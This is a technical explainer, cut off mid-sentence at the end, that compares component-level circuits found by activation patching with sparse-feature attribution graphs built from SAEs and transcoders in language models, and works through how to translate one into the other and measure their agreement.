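# Do component-level circuits and sparse-feature attribution graphs find the same computation in a language model?

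## Two ways of drawing a circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside such a network produce its outputs. Much of this research involves looking for circuits, which are small parts of the network that each account for one behaviour, such as choosing the right verb ending or adding two numbers. Researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph, with nodes for its parts and arrows for the influence of one part on another.

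The researcher chooses what counts as a part of a circuit. The older approach uses attention heads and MLP blocks, the components that the network's designers built into it. The newer approach uses features, which are directions inside the network that a separate network has learned to pick out. Features often match something a person can name, such as "plural noun" or "the word Digital". Researchers have now drawn both kinds of circuit for several of the same behaviours, sometimes in the same model. It is hard to tell whether the two kinds show the same computation, because they differ in much more than the size of their parts.

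### Heads, blocks and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Because the stream is a plain sum, layer 9 reads the output of layer 2 directly, added to the starting vector and the outputs of the other earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score per vocabulary item, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities.

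Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel; GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit papers study, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Its output at token $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the head's OV circuit, which fixes what the head moves. Another pair of matrices, the QK circuit, compares token $i$ with each candidate token $j$ and so fixes $A_{ij}$, which is where the head attends. The OV part is linear: double the input and the output doubles. The QK part runs through a softmax, a nonlinear function that makes the shares add up to one.

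The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token position at a time and is also nonlinear. The normalisation step before each block is another nonlinearity, because it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, recording every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified models they studied, which had no MLP blocks or normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. With the patterns frozen, an early head can still change what a later head moves, through a linear chain that remains visible, but it can no longer change where the later head attends.

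### Component-level circuits

Here, a component is a whole attention head or MLP block, treated as one node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric that scores it, then decide how finely to divide the model. Every component reads the sum of everything before it, so each earlier component has an edge to each later one, and the paper's graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers then remove as many nodes and edges as they can without losing the behaviour, and the subgraph that remains is the component-level circuit.

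The standard tool for removing things is activation patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". This task has the name indirect object identification, or IOI. Their metric was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test a component, one runs the model on a second, corrupted prompt with unrelated names, saves the component's output, and then reruns the original prompt with the saved value in place of the real one. If $m$ is the metric and $a$ the component's activation, the effect is

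$$m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" marks an intervention. A component whose replacement barely moves the metric can go.

The resulting circuit depends on the value patched in. Some researchers use zeros. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy, since later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output, so they used the mean over corrupted prompts from the same sentence template. Conmy and colleagues prefer the value from a single other prompt, arguing that zeros and means can push the network into states it never reaches by itself. With either kind of corrupted-prompt value, the choice of prompts determines which components can appear in the circuit. Wang and colleagues' corrupted sentences keep the grammar and change the names, so a head that only registered the grammar would look irrelevant.

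Plain activation patching measures a component's whole effect, including its effects through later components. Path patching measures only the effect along chosen paths. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output only along its direct paths to a target, such as the logits or the query computation of a later head. Working backwards from the logits, they found a circuit of 26 heads. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any number of paths.

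All this is slow, because every test needs its own run of the model. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ACDC automates the search, deleting each edge in turn if the output distribution hardly changes, but still pays the cost. Attribution patching gets around it with calculus. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation:

$$(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

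This estimates every node's effect at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. The estimates were poor on a task about completing Python documentation, where they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. Yet ranking edges by these estimates recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better, on average, than ACDC did. The estimates can therefore be useful for choosing edges even when their sizes are wrong, at least when the results are judged against hand-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues concede are imperfect.

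Two refinements of attribution patching come up again later. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values, which helps where the metric changes nonlinearly between them. RelP replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared its method and ordinary attribution patching with actual activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

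### From components to features

Whole heads and MLP blocks make awkward units of explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) points out that a large component plays many unrelated roles across the text a model sees. Single neurons are not much better, since most of them also respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

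Sparse dictionaries try to undo the spreading. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few entries in a long list of directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is the fixed direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Almost all the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. The constant $b$ is a bias, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

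An SAE describes the network's state at one place, but not how an MLP block turns the features before it into the features after it. In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), patching on one prompt might show that a "Polish surname" feature before an MLP block activates some feature after it. On another prompt, English surnames might activate the later feature equally well, but the first experiment would not show this, because the route through the block's neurons changes with the input.

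A transcoder fixes this by imitating the block. It learns to predict the MLP block's output from the block's input, under the same pressure to use few features:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it writes into the residual stream. The direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether training a transcoder to imitate an MLP makes its features harder to interpret. They judged 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE, without knowing which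 was which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder, with one dictionary for each MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at any layer is therefore the sum of contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones. CLTs give sparser graphs but take more compute to train.

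### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept the patching approach but used SAE features as the nodes. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Because the attention output is the sum of all the heads in a layer, the circuit shows which features are present there but not which head wrote them.

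The key step in Sparse Feature Circuits is to replace each activation with the sum of its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and an error term. This leaves the activation's value unchanged, but makes each feature and each error term a separate variable that one can patch or take gradients with respect to. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and they are kept as nodes so that the circuit doesn't leave out whatever the SAEs missed.

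From there the procedure resembles attribution patching on components. The inputs are typically pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect on the metric, mostly with gradients averaged over ten points between the node's values on the two prompts, and keep the nodes above a threshold. For an edge, they multiply the upstream node's change by its gradient into the downstream node and then by the downstream node's gradient into the metric. The resulting edge weight estimates how much the metric would change through that one connection. They average over examples. If the sentences follow a template, they treat a feature at different token positions as different nodes; otherwise, they sum over positions.

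To score the result they use faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric when everything outside the circuit takes its average value, $m(M)$ is the metric for the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ the metric when every node takes its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

### Attribution graphs and the local replacement model

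Ameisen and colleagues start from a single prompt and ask what produced a particular next token. Their answer is an attribution graph, and they build it on a rewritten copy of the model, the local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, lay out the construction step by step:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. Then swap every MLP block for its transcoder.
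2. The transcoders are imperfect, so add to each one's output the difference between what the real MLP block produced and what the transcoder predicts. These corrections are constants, valid for this prompt only. On this prompt the copy now matches the original exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their recorded values. The OV circuits stay live.
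4. Block gradients at the transcoder features themselves, so that each measured effect is a direct one and does not pass through a third feature.

After step 3, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature activates. A feature's input, before that threshold, is a weighted sum of whatever earlier nodes wrote. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

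where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vector to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of any heads in between. If the source has activation 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5, and the edges into a target sum to its input. One backward pass per target finds all of its incoming edges. The nodes are features, errors, input tokens and output logits. Errors have outgoing edges only, so the graph cannot trace what caused them.

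Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making such graphs, count these exact edges as an advantage over the gradient estimates in sparse feature circuits. They are an advantage, but they are exact only for the copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested how the original responds when a feature is changed. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first. When they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity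 of about 0.8) and drifted further apart with each layer after that.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Step 3 is the most consequential assumption in the construction. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model studied by Ameisen and colleagues continues with "DAG". An attribution graph can show that information travelled from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Digital". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it works mainly by steering attention.

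The IOI circuit is a harder case. Wang and colleagues found a group of heads that change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". This affects only where the later heads attend, and an edge in an attribution graph cannot represent that effect. The graph would show "Mary" reaching the end of the sentence, but not how the model ruled out "John".

Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed when they test the graph with interventions, so these tests do not expose the gap either.

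The argument for freezing is that it splits a hard problem in two and keeps the part that is often of interest. RelP provides some indirect support, since it also treats attention weights and normalisation as constants in its backward pass and still tracks real activation patching closely for MLP outputs. I would not give this too much weight, because RelP also changes several other rules and scores nodes against a corrupted prompt, which an attribution graph does not use. Later work on QK attribution tries to explain the attention patterns themselves in terms of features.

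### How the drawings differ by construction

| | Component-level circuit | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Attention heads, MLP blocks | SAE features, errors | Transcoder features, errors, tokens, logits |
| Edges | Effect on the metric of patching a connection, measured or estimated | Estimated effect on the metric through a connection | Linear contribution to the target's input |
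| Prompts | A dataset | A dataset, usually of pairs | One |
| Baseline input | Corrupted prompt, mean or zero | Paired prompt, or zero | None; contributions count from zero |
| Attention | Heads are nodes; patterns can change under patching | Gradients pass through the patterns | Patterns frozen; heads sit inside edges |

The difference in the baseline row affects which features appear in the circuit. For example, a feature that means roughly "this is a maths problem" might be active on every addition prompt. In an attribution graph, it can have strong edges to the answer because its activation is large. Patching from one sum to another leaves its activation unchanged, so its measured effect is zero and it drops out of the circuit. Neither result is a mistake, because the attribution graph covers everything that contributed to the output, while the patched circuit covers what made the output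 differ from some alternative. The circuit-tracer library can attribute from the difference between two logits, which makes the metrics more similar, but it still doesn't provide the comparison with a second input that patching does.

The two methods also differ in which components they include in the edges. In Wang and colleagues' path patching, a "direct" path from one head to another may run through MLP blocks, and they never intervene on those blocks when building their circuit. In an attribution graph, features stand in for the MLP blocks and the heads are part of the edges, though researchers can recover a head's share of an edge, called its head loading. So the two methods would give diagrams of the same sentence with no internal node in common, and both could be correct.

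### Why the choice of drawing matters

People use circuits to claim that a behaviour is located in particular parts of a model, for instance that certain heads do a task or that a certain feature represents a plan. If such a claim is right, removing those parts should remove the behaviour, and monitoring them should give warning of it. If a head circuit and a feature graph each pass their own tests but identify different parts of the model, the location assigned to the behaviour depends partly on the tool.

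This happens even between two tools of the same family. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) put them all in layer 1. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The CLT graph is easier to read, but they note that it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model also does this.

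The usual tests of faithfulness will not settle such disputes. A local replacement model's error terms guarantee that it reproduces the original model's output on its prompt, so a matching output is no evidence that the mechanism matches. A component circuit can score well while leaving much of the model unexamined. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first, but not after they knocked out all the blocks after the first together. Those blocks therefore contribute something that a circuit made only of attention heads cannot include.

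A mismatch between two drawings can also be an artefact of the comparison. It reflects a difference in what the methods find in the model only if it remains after translating both drawings into common units, and if both drawings use the same model, prompts and metric. Published pairs often differ in their model, prompts or metric.

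## Translating features into heads and layers, and back

To express both kinds of circuit in the same units, one can either add features up into components or break components down into features. This is mostly routine for MLP blocks. It is much harder for attention heads, because an attribution graph has no nodes for them and includes their effects only within its edges.

### Adding features up into MLP blocks

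A feature in a per-layer transcoder belongs to one MLP block. Once the error goes back in, the block's output on a token is exactly

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon$$

where $z_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. The block adds this vector to the residual stream, so its parts stay additive from there on. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) relies on the same property to trace features in image models.

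Now pick a target, such as the input to a later feature or the gap between two logits. With attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen, the direct route from the block to the target is a fixed linear map, which a single vector $g$ can represent. The block's contribution is

$$g \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i z_i\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + g \cdot \epsilon$$

The terms in the sum on the right are edges of the attribution graph. The left side is the whole block's direct contribution under the same frozen attention and normalisation. The two sides are equal for any transcoder, because the error term includes whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. If the transcoder is bad, most of the total is in the error term, and the features explain little of the block's contribution.

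This applies to one token position. A component-level circuit often treats a block as one node for the whole prompt, so one must also sum over positions. Other groupings work too. For example, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) sums the same kind of linear contributions by token to get a graph of which tokens influence which.

The trouble is cancellation. Suppose a block has two active features, with edges of +3.0 and −2.6 to the correct answer's logit. The error contributes +0.1 and the bias nothing. The block as a whole is worth

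$$3.0 - 2.6 + 0.1 = 0.5$$

If other blocks have effects of 2 or 3 each, a component-level search will probably discard this one, while the feature graph places two of its strongest nodes there. The two methods can still agree about where the computation happens, because the results differ only in when effects are added: the component-level search sums the feature effects within each block before comparing blocks, while the feature graph compares features individually.

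It also means that one should add the features' contributions before pruning the graph. When pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, then scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If the cut-off falls between the two features, the +3.0 stays and the −2.6 goes, so the block's total in the pruned graph is six times its real contribution. The gross total (5.7 here) is worth recording alongside the net total, because a big gap between them shows that the block's features oppose each other.

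Computing an edge between two blocks also requires choosing how to combine the target features. Contributions from many source features add up exactly at a single target feature, but a later block has many target features, and an extra 1.0 of input matters a lot for some and very little for others. When Ameisen and colleagues merge nodes into groups, they sum over the sources and take a weighted average over the targets. For a comparison with component-level edges, each target feature's effect on the metric is the more natural weight.

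Matching a component-level circuit found by patching also requires replacing each $z_i$ with its change from one prompt to the other. The bias then cancels, and the error term becomes the change in error. The result still measures only the direct effect with attention frozen. Patching the real block can also change later heads' attention patterns, so the two numbers can differ even if the translation is correct.

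Reading the same equation from left to right translates in the other direction, from a block to its features, and gives each feature's contribution. It usually does not link a feature to a specific neuron, because a feature draws on many neurons unless it matches a single one.

A model's architecture affects which edges can exist. Dunefsky and colleagues note that Pythia models compute the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel. A head in Pythia therefore cannot feed the MLP block of its own layer, whereas a head in GPT-2 can.

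### Cross-layer features have no single address

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the MLP output at layer $\ell$ mixes features from several layers, which breaks the link between features and blocks:

$$\text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \sum_i z_i^{\ell'}\, d_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell} + \epsilon_\ell$$

Suppose a hypothetical feature reads the residual stream at layer 3 and has an edge of 2.0 to the answer. Of this, 0.4 comes from what the feature writes at layer 3, 0.3 from what it writes at layer 5, and 1.3 from what it writes at layer 9. The attribution graph shows only the total because its edge formula sums over every layer the feature writes to, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also explains.

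For comparison with a component-level circuit, we should count each part of the feature's output under the layer it writes to. This gives each block the correct total, whereas counting everything under layer 3, where the feature reads, credits block 3 with 2.0 when its real output supplied 0.4. But counting by write layer splits the feature across three blocks, and correct totals don't show whether the steps in between were needed. The real block 9 computed its 1.3 from the stream at layer 9, which may include results from layers 4 to 8, while the CLT attributes that 1.3 to what was already present at layer 3.

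Interventions have the same problem, because adding a feature's decoder vector at each layer can double its effect. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may already cause the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. In their experiments on an acronym prompt, they ended the range at the layer that suppressed the logit most. That is reasonable for testing whether a group of features matters, but it makes the experiment poor evidence of which layers the group belongs to.

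A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describes a test on a two-layer network whose correct circuit is known because its weights were set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, which are true when their inputs differ, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did find the second step.

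The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which penalizes a CLT feature according to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes with equal strength to nine layers, that length is 3 times what it would be for one layer, not 9 times. Writing to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a network with 16 inputs makes lookup tables unusually easy. A commenter who tried penalizing each layer separately, on CLTs for Qwen 3, saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

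The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching set-up had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top logit came from layers 0 and 1, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth. The Gemma CLT and per-layer transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may account for some of that gap.

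The same researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, specifically how it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Using per-layer transcoders, they found late features, at layers 22 and 25, for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which looked like pure memorisation from early token features. Anyone matching that graph to a component-level circuit would see no role for the late MLP blocks. The researchers allow that the CLT graph could be accurate and the per-layer transcoders misleading, but suppressing the verb features changed the original model's output, so the features are hard to dismiss as artefacts of the transcoders.

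A residual-stream SAE feature is even harder to assign to a single component. The encoder's input is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks, so its dot product with the feature's encoder vector splits into one term for each. These terms show how much each component contributes to the feature, but a feature that ten components each support a little can't be matched to any one of them. Features from an SAE trained on an MLP block's output can be assigned to that block, but the SAE doesn't show how the block computed them.

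### Finding the heads inside an edge

When one feature influences another at a different token, attention must have carried the information. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target with encoder vector $e_t$, the part of the edge that passes through head $h$ alone is

$$a_s \cdot \alpha_h \cdot \left(e_t^{\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention that the head pays from the target's token to the source's token. The bracket, which depends only on weights, measures how well the head's OV circuit turns what the source writes into what the target reads. Here is an edge with two heads:

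| Head | Source activation | Attention | Weight product | Contribution | Share of edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 75% |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 25% |

Head A accounts for three quarters of the edge even though head B has twice the weight product. On a prompt where B attended only to the source token, B would contribute 6.0. Ranking heads by weight product can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by their contribution on a given prompt.

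Percentages are also hard to interpret when contributions have different signs. Adding a head C that contributes −0.9 reduces the edge to 1.5, which makes A's share 120%. Reporting the contributions themselves is safer.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) calls these contributions head loadings. Its graphs use SAE features, so the formula has the target's decoder vector in place of the encoder vector and also multiplies by the target's activation. The activation is the same for every head on an edge, so it doesn't change each head's share.

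A head's loadings sum to its whole direct contribution to the target if the sum covers everything in the stream at every source token, including errors and biases. Dunefsky and colleagues compute each source token's part of this total without splitting it by feature, by replacing $a_s d_s$ in the formula above with the entire stream at that token. They also represent heads as nodes in their graphs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same calculation to help interpret features automatically.

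None of this explains $\alpha_h$ itself, which comes from the frozen attention patterns.

### Chains of heads

So far each edge has used one head at a time. A feature in layer 2 and another in layer 5 can also connect through a head in one layer that passes information to a head in the next. At each layer in between, the signal either goes through a head or skips attention and stays in the residual stream. With 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small, that makes 13 options per layer, and over three layers

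$$13^3 = 2{,}197$$

routes. Only 36 of them use exactly one head. Another 432 use two, 1,728 use three, and one is the plain skip. Token positions multiply the count further, because a chain of two heads can stop at any token between the source and the target. Over all 12 layers of GPT-2 small there are about 23 trillion routes even before counting tokens.

Computing an edge is easy because one backward pass sums the contributions of all the routes without listing them. Dividing that total among the routes is harder because there can be too many to list. Kamath and colleagues point out that CLTs do not help, since their features can also be many layers apart. Each workaround involves a tradeoff.

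Kamath and colleagues settled on using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge joins features in adjacent layers, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. Every edge splits into a part carried by attention, a part carried by the MLP block and a part that stays in the stream. They call this checkpointing. However, they have to take gradients through the MLP blocks, so the MLP part is no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt in question. In effect, they give up the main advantage of transcoders to get a clear view of attention.

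One can keep the transcoders and add SAEs trained on the output of each attention block, so that every route must pass through a node after each attention step. Kamath and colleagues tried this and found that reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

**Multi-token transcoders** replace the attention blocks with sparse features that combinations of heads carry from one token to another. Each feature makes a single move, so chains disappear. But the unit of attention is now a feature instead of a head, so one still has to translate back to heads. Kamath and colleagues ran into the same build-up of error with this method.

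**Stopping one head at a time.** Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, keep the CLT graph and recompute an edge with all routes through one head blocked. The head's score is the drop:

$$\text{score}(h) = A_{s \to t} - A_{s \to t}^{\text{without } h}$$

This method needs no new dictionary and includes chains of heads, but it counts each chain once for every head in it. Suppose an edge of 2.0 consists of 1.0 through head A alone, 0.5 through head B alone and 0.5 through A and then B. Blocking A removes 1.5 and blocking B removes 1.0, so the scores add up to 2.5, or 125% of the edge. The scores are therefore good for ranking heads but misleading as shares of the edge. The method also takes several hours per graph on ordinary GPT-2, though Draye and colleagues cut this to minutes by retraining the model to use sparse attention.

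For a comparison with a component-level circuit, stopping heads looks like the best of the four methods. It works on the same transcoder graph being compared, and stopping a head resembles patching it, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. Checkpointing gives cleaner shares, but it computes them on a different graph.

### Splitting a head into features

A researcher may instead start with a head in a known circuit and want to learn what it writes. The attention SAEs in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues can't show this, because their input is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in a layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains the SAE on the heads' concatenated outputs, before the output matrix mixes them. In GPT-2 small, this input consists of 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one per head, and every feature direction divides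 into the same 12 blocks.

A feature can be assigned to heads in two ways. The first compares the sizes of the 12 segments of the feature's decoder vector, one per head, and needs no prompt. The second runs a prompt and splits the feature's activation into a contribution from each head. If attention patterns are frozen, each contribution can be split further by source token. The second method is the one to compare with a circuit, because a head can have a large segment in the decoder vector but contribute nothing on the prompts the circuit covers. Some features will spread over many heads, which is the reverse of the original difficulty, because several heads write the feature together and none writes it alone.

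A head's inputs can also be split by feature. Once the normalisation is frozen, a head's query is a linear function of the stream at the current token, so each feature in that stream contributes its own part to the query. The same is true of keys at earlier tokens. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for head 0 in layer 10, which is part of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The circuit picks "Mary" over "John", and this head is one of its "name movers", which attend to the right name and copy it. S-inhibition heads steer its queries away from "John".

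In this breakdown, the S-inhibition heads contribute features for the repeated name ("John") and for the order of the two names, but nothing significant about "Mary". Two name movers in layer 9 supply features for "Mary", which enter the query of head 0 in layer 10. A component-level graph can show both kinds of connection but not the different information they carry. The dictionary was supervised, meaning that the researchers chose in advance which attributes it would represent. Other ways of computing dictionaries gave less sparse and less readable results, so an ordinary SAE would probably not produce as clear a breakdown.

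Multiplying the parts of a query by the parts of a key splits the attention score into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Even 50 active features on each side make 2,500 pairs. A more important limitation is that a head's attention to a token depends on how that token's score compares with all the others, which a breakdown of one score leaves out.

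### Linking features and heads by weights alone

All of this, apart from the first way of assigning attention features to heads, requires a prompt. It would be convenient to know in advance which heads a feature can affect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pass each SAE feature's decoder vector through the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. The results, $q_i$ and $k_j$, show how feature $i$ would change what a token looks for and how feature $j$ would change how attractive a token is. For each head, every pair of features then gets a score:

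$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. Liu and Deng turn each row of scores into simulated attention, as if every feature in the dictionary were a token competing for it. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, over 95% of its simulated attention goes to ten other features. It is a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

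They checked these labels in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by removing features on real prompts. They compared each specialist with a control feature of similar size, active at the same token. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention far more than removing the control did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across layers and models. For key hubs, the ratios ranged from 9 to 37.

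These effects are large, but each test used the prompt on which the feature is most active, and the method covers only one layer ahead. It also normalises each feature separately, while the model normalises the whole residual stream. The competition between features is artificial too, since real tokens contain many features at once and most pairs of features in the dictionary never occur together.

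That last point has a parallel in transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights between cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features with how often the features were active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They call this interference, which arises by accident when millions of features are packed into one stream. A strong weight between a feature and a head is therefore a reason to check whether they interact on actual prompts, but it doesn't show by itself that the connection is part of the circuit.

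One can also start from the head and do without a dictionary. A singular value decomposition rewrites a head's query-key matrix as a list of paired directions, $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The attention score between a query token $r$ and a key token $s$ becomes

$$\sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot s)$$

In GPT-2 small, a head's singular value decomposition has at most 64 terms, compared with thousands of feature pairs. If the head responds to particular features, the singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ might be the directions of those features. One could check by measuring the angle between each singular vector and the decoder vectors of an SAE.

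Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out when this should succeed. They proved that if a head must attend exactly when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token, training leaves it with a single pair of singular vectors. These match the two features exactly if all the features together spread evenly in all directions. If the features crowd together, the match is distorted in a predictable way. Multiplying the singular vectors by the features' covariance before comparing them with the features improves the match significantly. In a toy model whose features were about as crowded as those in GPT-2's most crowded layers, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75 (1 is a perfect match).

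If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for a head's attention to a given token. They tested this in real models, and in the heads of Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, one to four were typically enough. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the strengths the same, so it depends on the directions. The most important terms often had some of the smallest $\sigma_k$, so keeping only a head's strongest directions can discard the ones it uses on the task.

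If a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some of them must share a direction, and a singular vector then corresponds to a mixture of features. Franco and colleagues used SAE features from GPT-2 to estimate how crowded the model's features are, but they did not match individual features to singular vectors in GPT-2, so the correspondence is still a prediction for real models.

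## How to measure agreement between two circuits

Once two circuits have been translated into the same units, they can agree in three senses. They may use the same locations (heads, layers and token positions). They may have the same causal effect, so that disabling one also disables the other. Or they may describe the same algorithm, so that both lead to the same predictions about new prompts. Two circuits can agree in one sense but not the others, so each sense needs its own test.

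### Same locations

Let $A$ be the set of components in the component-level circuit, and $B$ the set of components that the feature circuit translates to. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either set:

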